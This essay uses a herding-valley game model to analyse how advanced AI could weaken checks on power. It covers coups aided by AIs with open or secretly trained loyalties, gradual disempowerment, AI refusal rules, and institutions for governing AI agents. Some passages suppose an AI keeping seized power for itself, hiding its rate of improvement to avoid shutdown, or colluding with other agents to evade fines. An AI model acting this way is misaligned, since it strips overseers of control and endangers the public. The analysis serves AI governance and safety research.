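Joint resistance works because a ruler needs other people. Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on authoritarian government, that "no dictator rules alone." They report an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that, of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, coups removed 205. A competent subordinate is more likely to betray a dictator successfully, so dictators tend to surround themselves with loyal, incompetent people and end up badly informed.

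Officials who receive an unlawful order face a version of the citizens' problem. A policeman who refuses to fire on a crowd is in much less danger if his colleagues refuse too. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, argue that officials also have a reason to refuse if they expect the next government to follow the law and not to enforce its predecessor's unlawful acts.

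AI could remove most of these worries for the ruler. With a system that was both capable and obedient, the ruler would no longer have to choose between competence and loyalty. Human guards may hesitate to act against a crowd because they have relatives in it or fear being put on trial later, and neither reason would apply to machines. If machines also herded the cattle and collected the taxes, a strike would hardly matter.

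Let π be the chance that joint resistance brings the ruler down, which was 1 in the example so far. If the ruler seizes cattle and both groups resist, he ends up with 3 if he survives and 0 if he falls, an average of 3(1 − π). His expected loss from the resistance is 3π. The Dinka get 2π on average if they resist alongside the Nuer, and 1 if they submit.

| π | Ruler's expected loss from joint resistance | Ruler's average if he seizes cattle | Dinka average if both groups resist |
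|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The ruler gets a payoff of 2 if he respects the limit. Respecting it stops being an equilibrium when π drops below one-third, because his expected loss from seizing the cattle is then less than the 1 he gains. He then takes the cattle even if every citizen resists.

The limit becomes fragile well before then. Once π is below one-half, the Dinka lose by resisting this year even with the Nuer's full support, though they might still fight to protect their cattle in later years or because they are furious. AI surveillance could also make resistance a net loss without making the ruler harder to topple. If resisting took 1.5 from the Dinka's payoff instead of 1, they would need π to be above 0.75.

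The ruler's threshold also depends on what he is trying to do. Take a ruler who expects ten more years in office, worth 20 in total if he keeps to the rules. If he seizes cattle once and then goes back to the rules, surviving gives him 21, so a π of about 5% is enough to deter him. But if surviving the first challenge would let him seize cattle every year, he would get 30, and the threshold is again one-third. A small chance of being overthrown deters occasional abuses much better than it deters an attempt to remove the limits permanently.

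### A sudden seizure

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in April 2025 that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, carry out such an attempt. They had in mind heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and described three ways AI would help.

First, a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that were openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that he wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside. Second, someone with access to the training process could give AIs a secret loyalty. Governments and armies would deploy these AIs after they passed ordinary tests, and AIs that helped build their successors could give them the same loyalty. Third, a few people inside a leading AI project might have sole access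 to abilities nobody else could match, such as designing weapons, breaking into computer networks or planning strategy.

An open loyalty would visibly lower π, so the Nuer and the Dinka might object while they still had some leverage. If the loyalty were secret, they and most of the ruler's officials would go on believing that π was high, and the constitution would look as secure as ever until the coup.

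A plotter who relies on machines also puts himself at risk, because an AI able to seize a country for him might also be able to keep it for itself, and he would have few people left to help him get it back. This should worry a careful plotter, but one who believed a rival was about to try the same thing might go ahead anyway.

Coups also depend on what people believe about one another. Most officers will join the side they expect to win, so a convincing false report that the capital has fallen can help a coup as much as several battalions would. Egorov and Sonin set out a simple model of how far a ruler can manipulate such beliefs. Suppose citizens will keep a ruler only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that he is strong, and they currently put the chance at 40%. With no further information, they would remove him. He therefore sets up a news service that reports he is strong whenever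 he is, and two-thirds of the time when he is weak. Citizens hear that report 80% of the time. It is right half the time they hear it, which is just enough for them to leave him in office.

The ruler's propaganda fails if he has too much control over the news. If citizens think there is more than a two-thirds chance that he can rewrite the reports afterwards, they ignore the news. An AI that gave him complete control of the media might therefore ruin his propaganda. It could still keep the Nuer and the Dinka from coordinating resistance, because people who believe nothing they hear can't learn whether their neighbours are about to resist.

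### A slow loss of leverage

People could also lose their hold over a government without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if no ruler or AI set out to take power. According to the paper, economies and states mostly serve people, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can function without them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of all spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

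Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, treat this need as a main reason states became more responsive to their citizens. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had to provide schools and often had to extend political rights. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies could be in a similar position.

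A seizure breaks a known rule on a particular day, so both groups of citizens can tell from the constitution when to react. Slow disempowerment involves no such event. Suppose π starts at 0.9 in the valley and falls by 0.05 a year, as the ruler lawfully replaces guards, clerks and tax collectors with machines that do the work better. For eleven years he does best by respecting the limit on seizures. In the twelfth, π reaches 0.3 and he does better by breaking it. In Greif and Laitin's terms, π is a quasi-parameter, which people treat as fixed while it slowly changes.

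Even if the ruler never seizes a cow, he could close the schools, since he no longer needs educated herders, or stop consulting the elders about the tax. Kulveit and colleagues describe countries where elections continue while politicians rely on AI to recommend and draft laws and to interpret existing ones. Citizens might be richer than before but have much less say in how they are governed. In the worst case, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

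Some obvious remedies would solve one problem but create another. If people lost their wages, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would relieve the poverty, but citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, and a government that disliked their politics could threaten to stop their payments. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

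The slow loss also makes a coup easier. An attempt to seize the valley in the first year would probably fail, but after the machines had taken over most of the work, a plotter would need very few accomplices.

### Why a ruler might still need other people

A ruler with an army of machines still needs chips, electricity and spare parts, and much of this comes from other countries. Foreign suppliers can refuse to sell, and a hostile neighbour can take advantage of a civil war. These pressures keep π up, possibly above one-third for a long time. But suppliers protect the valley's constitution only if they care about it or profit from it, and many have willingly sold weapons to dictators. Competition between states can restrain a ruler, but Kulveit and colleagues also expect it to push governments to automate their armies and offices, because those that keep people in charge may fall behind.

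Rivals inside the regime may be a better safeguard. Egorov and Sonin cite research suggesting that authoritarian countries often rest on a balance between factions that can't defeat one another. Unless a ruler could hold every password himself, he would have to divide control of the machines among several commanders, and he would still have to keep them content.

AI could also help citizens by translating between the Nuer and the Dinka, spotting violations early, and letting each group check whether the other was serious about resisting. If b is the chance that the Nuer will join in, the Dinka gain from resisting this year when 2bπ is more than 1. At π = 0.8, b must be above 62.5%, so an assistant that raised it from 50% to 90% would preserve the limit on the ruler. At π = 0.5, even complete certainty about the Nuer isn't enough. Better communication can solve the coordination problem, but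 it can't replace lost leverage. The AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, which would argue and negotiate on people's behalf, would also lack leverage unless they controlled something the ruler needed.

One objection is that constitutions have survived railways, radio and computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do others. Someone still had to know which sums to give the calculator, for example. Governments therefore went on needing people, and the survival of constitutions in those conditions is little evidence that they would survive once governments no longer need people. This argument is convincing for an economy in which AI does nearly everything. It is less convincing for the years before that, when people might remain essential in enough jobs to keep π high.

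*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If unrest or a broken supply chain interrupted it, π might stop falling well before it reached one-third. But constitutions have sometimes failed under ordinary politics, without AI. Egorov and Sonin note that Turkey and Venezuela held competitive elections for decades before turning back towards authoritarian rule.

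### Could AIs do the refusing?

If machines replaced the soldiers and clerks who might have refused an order, developers could try to build machines that refuse too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended auditing AIs for secret loyalties and setting rules against AIs helping with coups. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has included such a rule in a long document it calls Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training.

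Anthropic's reasoning there is close to Weingast's. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and AI could make those others unnecessary. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society is also on a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments.

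If AIs did most of a ruler's work and all of them refused, he would be about as vulnerable as when people did it. Copies of one model would also not need to guess what the others were going to do, which is the hardest part of refusing together for people. As with the ten AIs guarding the valley, copies that all decide alike are a worse safeguard than independent officials if each is unlikely to obey, but a better one if each is likely to. Suppose a ruler needs at least 60 of 100 officials to obey an unlawful order, and each official, human or AI, is 70% likely to obey. Enough officials would obey about 99% of the time if they decided independently, but only 70% of the time if they were copies that all decided alike.

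Human officials influence one another, so real figures would fall between these. The larger difference is that nobody can change the minds of 100 officials with a software update. Anthropic asks Claude not to deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being retrained or shut down. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or that the company's own oversight has gone badly wrong, it should stop helping and become passive. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify an AI's judgement, and an AI that fought its overseers by mistake could be very dangerous. This seems sensible for now, but it means a ruler who took control of the company could train the refusal out of every copy.

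A ruler whose AI refuses an order might be able to use a different model. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models but not necessarily its specialised ones, and the ruler could also turn to another developer or to a model that anyone can download and modify. AI refusal can replace human refusal only if the ruler has no obedient substitute, which depends on who controls training and whether they can bind themselves in advance.

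Someone also has to decide what counts as illegitimate. If the machines in an army all followed one company's criteria, that company would have a veto over an elected government. Hadfield and Weingast's account suggests tying the machines' refusal to a classification the public already shares, such as the rulings of the country's courts. It also gives a reason to publish the criteria, because a plotter who knows the machines will refuse may never start, and a human officer who knows it can refuse with more confidence.

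None of this does much about the slow loss of leverage, because there may be no order to refuse. An AI that takes over the valley's tax office does lawful and useful work, but π still falls by another 0.05, even if the AI collects the right amount from every herder and treats the Nuer and the Dinka alike.

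## What could make a boundary hold

The border in the Sobat valley fails once the Nuer would win more than three-quarters of their fights, and a visible commitment or an altered land registry could break it well before that. Trade, allies, early promises, physical barriers and the powerful agent's own aims might each help it hold. None of them prevents every kind of shift, so it matters which ones a weaker party relies on.

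### Being needed

Suppose the Nuer buy salt from the Dinka, and the trade is worth T to the Nuer for each patch of land they leave alone. A raid would end it. Staying at home now pays 1 + T, while raiding still pays 4p − 2, so the Nuer do best to stay at home as long as

p ≤ (3 + T)/4.

If T is 0.4, the border holds until the Nuer win 85% of fights. If T is 1 or more, it holds even if they are certain to win.

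Living side by side for a long time wouldn't have the same effect. The political scientist James Fearon describes two gunslingers in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. The threat of retaliation protects neither of them, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a dead man can't retaliate. The salt trade deters the Nuer because it stops by itself once the people who make the salt are gone. Salib and Goldstein's trading AIs keep the peace for the same reason.

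Trade is less useful against a commitment. If the Nuer visibly send their herds south and the Dinka leave, the Nuer get 2 from each southern patch instead of 1. The Dinka could stop selling them salt, which would deter the Nuer if T were above 1. But the Dinka also profit from the trade and would need the income more after losing their pasture, so the Nuer may expect them to keep selling. Hardly anyone would give up a whole trade because the line had moved by a fiftieth of the valley. The Nuer might also be able to seize the salt pans and run them, which would add to what they gain by advancing.

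A powerful AI would probably learn to make what it used to buy. Suppose the Nuer win 90% of fights, so the border holds only if T is at least 0.6. If T starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year as Nuer machines get better at extracting salt, the border holds for four years, but in the fifth the Nuer do better by raiding. For people who live on rent and sell nothing, T starts at zero.

Fear of losing trade can damage peace as much as losing it does. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites work by Dale Copeland suggesting that trade supports peace only while states don't fear that their partners will cut them off. A Nuer leader who expects a salt embargo next year has less to lose by raiding this year, and might raid to get the salt. The Dinka should therefore be careful about how often they threaten an embargo.

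### Neighbours who would fight

Suppose the Nuer win 90% of fights against the Dinka alone, but only 60% if the newcomers help the Dinka. If the newcomers help with probability a, the Nuer win with probability 0.9 − 0.3a, which is below 0.75 when a is above one-half. So if the Nuer raid only when their chance of winning is at least 0.75, an ally who will probably help the Dinka is enough to prevent a raid.

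The same ally may not be enough if the Nuer have committed to coming. A Dinka herder who is sure they are coming gets 2 − 4p by fighting and 1 by leaving, so he fights only if the Nuer would win less than 25% of the time. If the ally reduces their chances to 60%, he is still better off leaving, unless the ally is willing to fight in his place.

The Nuer can also try to buy the newcomers off. If the newcomers stay out, a raid is worth 1.6 to the Nuer instead of 1, so the Nuer can offer them up to 0.6 per patch and still gain. The guarantee lasts only if the newcomers value the border at more than that, perhaps because they fear being raided next. Otherwise they take the payment, or they join the raid for a share of the south and the Dinka face two enemies instead of the one they expected.

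Speed also matters, because allies can't help if the war ends before they arrive. Fearon shows that no peaceful division can last if the advantage of striking first is too large. If p_f is a side's chance of winning when it attacks first and p_s is its chance when it attacks second, peace can't be sustained when p_f − p_s is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what they are fighting over. With chances of 80% and 30%, those costs would have to be at least half the prize for peace to be sustainable. Fearon doubts that states have often been in this position, and finds no sign that leaders thought this way even in July 1914. Machines that could occupy a pasture in an hour might bring rivals closer to it.

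### Promises made before power shifts

Developers may be stronger than an AI today even if they will be weaker later. They can still retrain it or shut it down, so they might use that power to extract a promise of future restraint. But a party that is about to become stronger has a commitment problem, because it can't bind its future self.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the valley yields one unit of grass a year for the two peoples to divide. Each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, so the whole future is worth 10 units. A war would settle ownership for good but ruin a fifth of the pasture. The Nuer would have a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance from next year on.

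If the Dinka fight now, they get 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. If they wait, the most the Nuer can give them this year is the whole valley, worth 1. From next year the Nuer could get 0.72 a year by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves the Dinka at most 0.28 a year, worth 2.52 today. Waiting therefore brings the Dinka 3.52 at best, so they attack. An even split for ever would give each side 5, and both would prefer it to war, but next year the Nuer would have no reason to stick to it.

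Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let M₁ be what the rising side could secure by force, M₂ what the declining side could secure, B the value of everything there is to divide, and δ the weight on next year. Bargaining fails when

δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side is how much the rising party's power grows (6.48 − 4 = 2.48 in the example), and the right side is how much peace saves (10 − 8 = 2).

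The Dinka attack because they fear the terms they would have to accept in peacetime, even if they are sure the Nuer will never attack them. Neither side has hidden motives or misjudges the other. People might shut down a peaceful AI out of the same fear, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to hide how fast it was improving. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

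A slower shift would prevent the war but not save the border. Suppose the Nuer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90% in equal steps over eight years. Next year the Dinka could still get 3.6 by fighting, worth 3.24 today, so the Nuer can keep the peace by leaving them 76% of this year's grass. But the share the Nuer need to leave them falls each year, and by the end it is only 8%. Monteiro and Debs write that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause such wars are exceedingly rare, though that record comes from economies run by people.

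A promise can protect the border itself only if it is backed by something that still matters after the shift. While the two sides are still equal, the Nuer could post a bond by leaving cattle or money with an outsider, who would give it to the Dinka if the Nuer ever crossed the line. In the original Sobat game, a bond worth K to the Nuer for each patch raises the threshold to (3 + K)/4, just as trade does. But the outsider must stay beyond the Nuer's reach, and the Nuer must still value the bond. A deposit that seems enormous today could be trivial to an AI economy a thousand times larger.

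The Nuer could also give up some of their future strength. Fearon suggests this briefly, and Chadefaux works it out in *Bargaining over power* (2011). In his basic model, two states bargain over both territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. War never happens, however large or sudden the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state can hand over enough of those resources to make its restraint believable. States have done similar things. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to limit their intermediate-range missiles. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometres along the whole German border, though Germany declared war on France four days later.

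Chadefaux names third parties, domestic politics and fungibility as reasons why the drawbacks of such deals can be too great. Fungibility looks like the most serious of these for AI. A missile is useful for little except war, but the chips used to plan a raid are also used to plan the grazing, so giving them up means giving up income. Software adds another difficulty, because an AI that hands over a copy of its best program still has the program.

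Handing over control to AIs in stages would let people stop partway, but some concessions make the next one harder to refuse. In 1939 the Finns declined to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because they expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon adds that this problem causes war only if even the smallest possible transfer would sharply change the odds of victory. A staged handover is therefore most promising where people can divide control into small pieces and take each piece back, but it doesn't help them if they continue to the last stage.

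### Walls and keys

If the two peoples dig a channel along the old riverbed and fill it with water, raids become harder even for a neighbour that wants no salt and fears no allies. Encryption can be a stronger barrier, because winning fights doesn't help anyone break a code. But a raider can still threaten the person who holds the key.

But somebody has to dredge the channel. Dredgers expect to be paid and expect their neighbours to do their share, so the channel depends on conventions too. If Nuer machines took over the dredging because they did it better, the Nuer could let the channel silt up whenever they liked. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, another forum post, proposes using cryptography and formal proofs to guard critical computers, so that only programs with the right keys can read or change a given part of memory. The system can enforce a list of who has access,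 but someone outside it has to write the list.

Cryptography seems most useful here for protecting the signal. If the Nuer and the Dinka both kept signed copies of the land registry, the Nuer couldn't secretly move the line, but they could still persuade the Dinka to sign a new version.

Critch's definition of a boundary as a causal separation, and davidad's use of it, were not supposed to depend on anyone's opinion. In the comments on the post, davidad defines piercing such a boundary using a simplified model of a person, in which the world affects them only through channels such as the senses and ordinary physical contact. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse than a version of it that lets influences bypass those channels. A sound that damages the brain does this, but ordinary speech doesn't.

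A reader asked davidad about harder cases. Davidad answers that destroying all of someone's food sources without touching the person would almost surely not be a violation, so an AI would also need a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food. Encasing someone's house in concrete with them inside probably would be a violation, because people can normally walk to the nearby streets. Showing someone an advertisement that leads them into a bad trade is a "maybe". Davidad considers this a weak point of the whole concept, because the test compares an AI's influence with what is typical, and existing advertising is already pretty bad.

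Relying on what is typical is a serious problem for conventional boundaries. Each year's intrusions can become part of the next year's normal conduct, and a regularly updated model will then stop flagging them. A grazing right is vulnerable to this because it consists of what people are used to, while bodies are fairly safe because lungs need air regardless.

Davidad suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all, a drastic remedy for persuasion. Other AIs, isolated and of about human ability, would reject any action they could interpret as a meaningful message. This would stop an AI from talking the Dinka out of their land, but also from warning them of a flood. It also isn't clear which actions the ban would cover, since even driving a herd south in full view can convey a message.

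Other readers doubted that any such barrier could hold against an AI trying to get round it. One pointed out that an attacker could hurt a man without crossing his boundary, by creating minds he would care about and hurting them instead. People could patch every hole they found, but a cleverer attacker would find others. Another reader suspected that any precise definition would either leave easy ways to destroy someone or forbid so much that ordinary life would violate it. Someone replied that the reader hadn't shown this for every possible definition. Even so, designers can test a barrier only against the attacks they think of.

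Consent adds another difficulty, because people sometimes want to open their own boundaries, to a surgeon for example. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says that Critch's fuller idea of "boundary protocols", which would allow this, would be strictly better than his own, but that he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

### An AI with no reason to move the line

All of these safeguards assume that the Nuer want the south. An AI that herds for them could instead care about the border for its own sake. If it counted trespassing as a loss of 1, it would never gain by raiding, and neither would a herder with a strong enough conscience.

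Its developers would have to decide exactly what it should care about. If it cared about the riverbed itself, it would keep enforcing that line after both peoples had agreed to a better one. An AI that cared about whatever line people currently accept could still get them to accept a different one. Ideally, it would follow the accepted line as it changed and have no preference about where it lay.

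*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train something like this. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. An ordinary agent tries to increase its reward by any route, including through the delicate part. Under a path-specific objective, the agent gets credit only for effects that reach the reward by other routes. Its trainers work out how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had taken some default action, and score every plan as if the delicate part had developed that way.

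In one example, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the short path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

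In the valley, the delicate part is what the Dinka expect. Here is how an AI working for the Nuer would score its options, taking as the default that the Dinka go on defending the old line:

| Option | What the Nuer would really get | What the AI gets credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the border | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Commit visibly to grazing everywhere | 2 | 1 |
| Claim an extra tenth of the valley | 1.6 | 1.4 |
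| Graze everywhere, with p = 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

The AI no longer gains by making a commitment or moving the line, because both tactics work only if the Dinka change their minds. This is a notable advantage over trade and allies, which do little against either tactic. But the AI still raids if it is strong enough to profit even when the Dinka fight for every patch. It would also move in if the Dinka abandoned the south because of a drought, much as the other agent takes the short path.

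Removing the incentive doesn't remove side effects either. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested a path-specific objective in a simulated news recommender, where users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The objective slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and interests drifted a little even when the recommendations were random. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove. A border that most people respect only while they think most others do isn't stable, because a machine that accidentally alarms the Dinka can ruin it as thoroughly as one that tries to.

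The trainers also need to know what would have happened under the default action. They generally can't learn this from experiments when effects unfold over several steps, so they have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. For a whole society's expectations, they would need a very good simulation.

### How much influence is acceptable?

Developers could go further and forbid an AI to influence norms at all, by accident or on purpose. But almost everything a powerful agent does affects what people expect of one another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem for individual preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They define influence as any change from how a person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. When they required an AI to have no such influence, doing nothing was the only optimal policy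 in most of their examples.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe in them. An AI that maximises Bob's moment-to-moment satisfaction converts him, because he is dissatisfied for one day and satisfied on the days that follow. They also tried allowing influence only if every possible version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Under that rule the AI does nothing, because Bob as he is now and Bob as a believer would disagree about the result.

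A border raises the same question. If an AI moved the line to the acacias, Dinka who grew up with the new line might approve of it, although their grandparents would have been horrified. Relying on the grandchildren's opinion would let an AI justify almost any shift that lasted long enough, but if it relied on the grandparents' opinion, it could never allow a reform.

"Doing nothing" is also a strange standard for a machine that already manages the herds, because if it stopped, the cattle would wander south and the Dinka might think they had been sent there deliberately.

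In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) allow an AI some influence over a person's preferences but limit how much. They compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a reference policy, and cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. They leave the choice of reference policy open as a value judgement. It might be minimal intervention in some settings, while for an AI tutor it might be what a human tutor would have done. They accept that using no intervention as the reference isn't enough where people's preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction.

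With a limit of 5% of the valley, the AI that moved the line south by 2% a year would have to stop in the third year instead of taking 20% in ten. But if the Nuer replaced their AI every three years and measured each new one from wherever the line was then, five AIs could move it by 25% without any of them exceeding its limit. Five AIs working at the same time could do the same. A useful limit would therefore have to cover all the AIs together and be measured from a fixed starting point. Someone would have to choose that starting point and decide which changes count as the Dinka's own, and the Nuer and the Dinka are unlikely to agree about either.

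### Institutions built for AI agents

It may be easier to control what AIs gain from their actions than what they want. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes surrounding AI agents with an institution that works whatever their goals are. A public document lists prohibited actions and their penalties. One program checks the agents' actions and messages for violations, and another imposes the penalties. An agent might move from "active" to "warning", then to "fined" and "suspended", losing abilities along the way, and could regain its status by behaving well.

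The supporting proof is that if the penalty for breaking a rule is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking it, no agent benefits from breaking it alone. At p = 0.9, a raid gains the Nuer 0.6, so any larger fine would protect the border. If the monitor caught only half of all raids, the fine would have to be above 1.2.

This proof doesn't cover agents that break the rule together, although Pierucci and colleagues count collusion among the main dangers. In the valley with three equal peoples, a lone raider ends up with 0.5 instead of 1, so a designer who followed the formula wouldn't set a fine. But two peoples who raided the third would gain 0.5 each. A fine of more than 0.5 on each would fix this case, but the designer would have to anticipate the coalition.

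Pierucci and colleagues also argue that institutions are easier to check than agents. The number of pairs of agents that might misbehave together grows roughly with the square of the population, while the rules need checking only once. But whether a fine is large enough depends on what groups of agents could gain, which can change whenever a new agent arrives.

The bigger assumption is that the enforcer works. Suspending an agent is easy if it runs on somebody else's computers, and much harder if it owns the computers or could take them over. Pierucci and colleagues point out that human institutions also draw on conscience and reputation, which AIs may lack, so their proposed institution relies on formal penalties alone and has no backup if those fail. Their rules also stay fixed while the agents act, but a powerful agent might influence the people who write them. The institution suits large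 numbers of ordinary agents, such as the pricing and booking systems companies already use, better than it suits one agent stronger than its enforcer.

### A rule for whoever becomes strongest

A rule can deal with that case by limiting whichever party gets ahead. The Nuer, the Dinka and the newcomers might agree, for example, that none of them may own more than a certain number of machines. Each might accept a limit that could one day apply to itself, because the limit could also protect it.

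How attractive such a rule is to each side depends on its chance of winning. Suppose one of the two peoples in the earlier example will become strong enough to take the whole valley. Without a rule, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, so a people that thinks it has a chance r of winning expects 1 + r. With a rule that preserves the border, it gets 1.5, so it prefers the rule only if r is below 0.5. If the race to get ahead would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2, it prefers the rule if r is below 0.7. Such agreements are easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win, and a company or country that already has a clear lead in AI will find them much less appealing.

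A limit on the number of machines may not be enough, because the leader can still improve its software or gain influence over the people who set the limit. The others would need to watch every route by which the leader could turn an advantage into power over them, and revise the rule as new routes appeared.

Finally, the others have to act while they still can. If the leader's chance of winning rose by 0.05 a year and the others took three years to agree on a response, they would have to start before that chance reached 0.6, when the border still looked safe.
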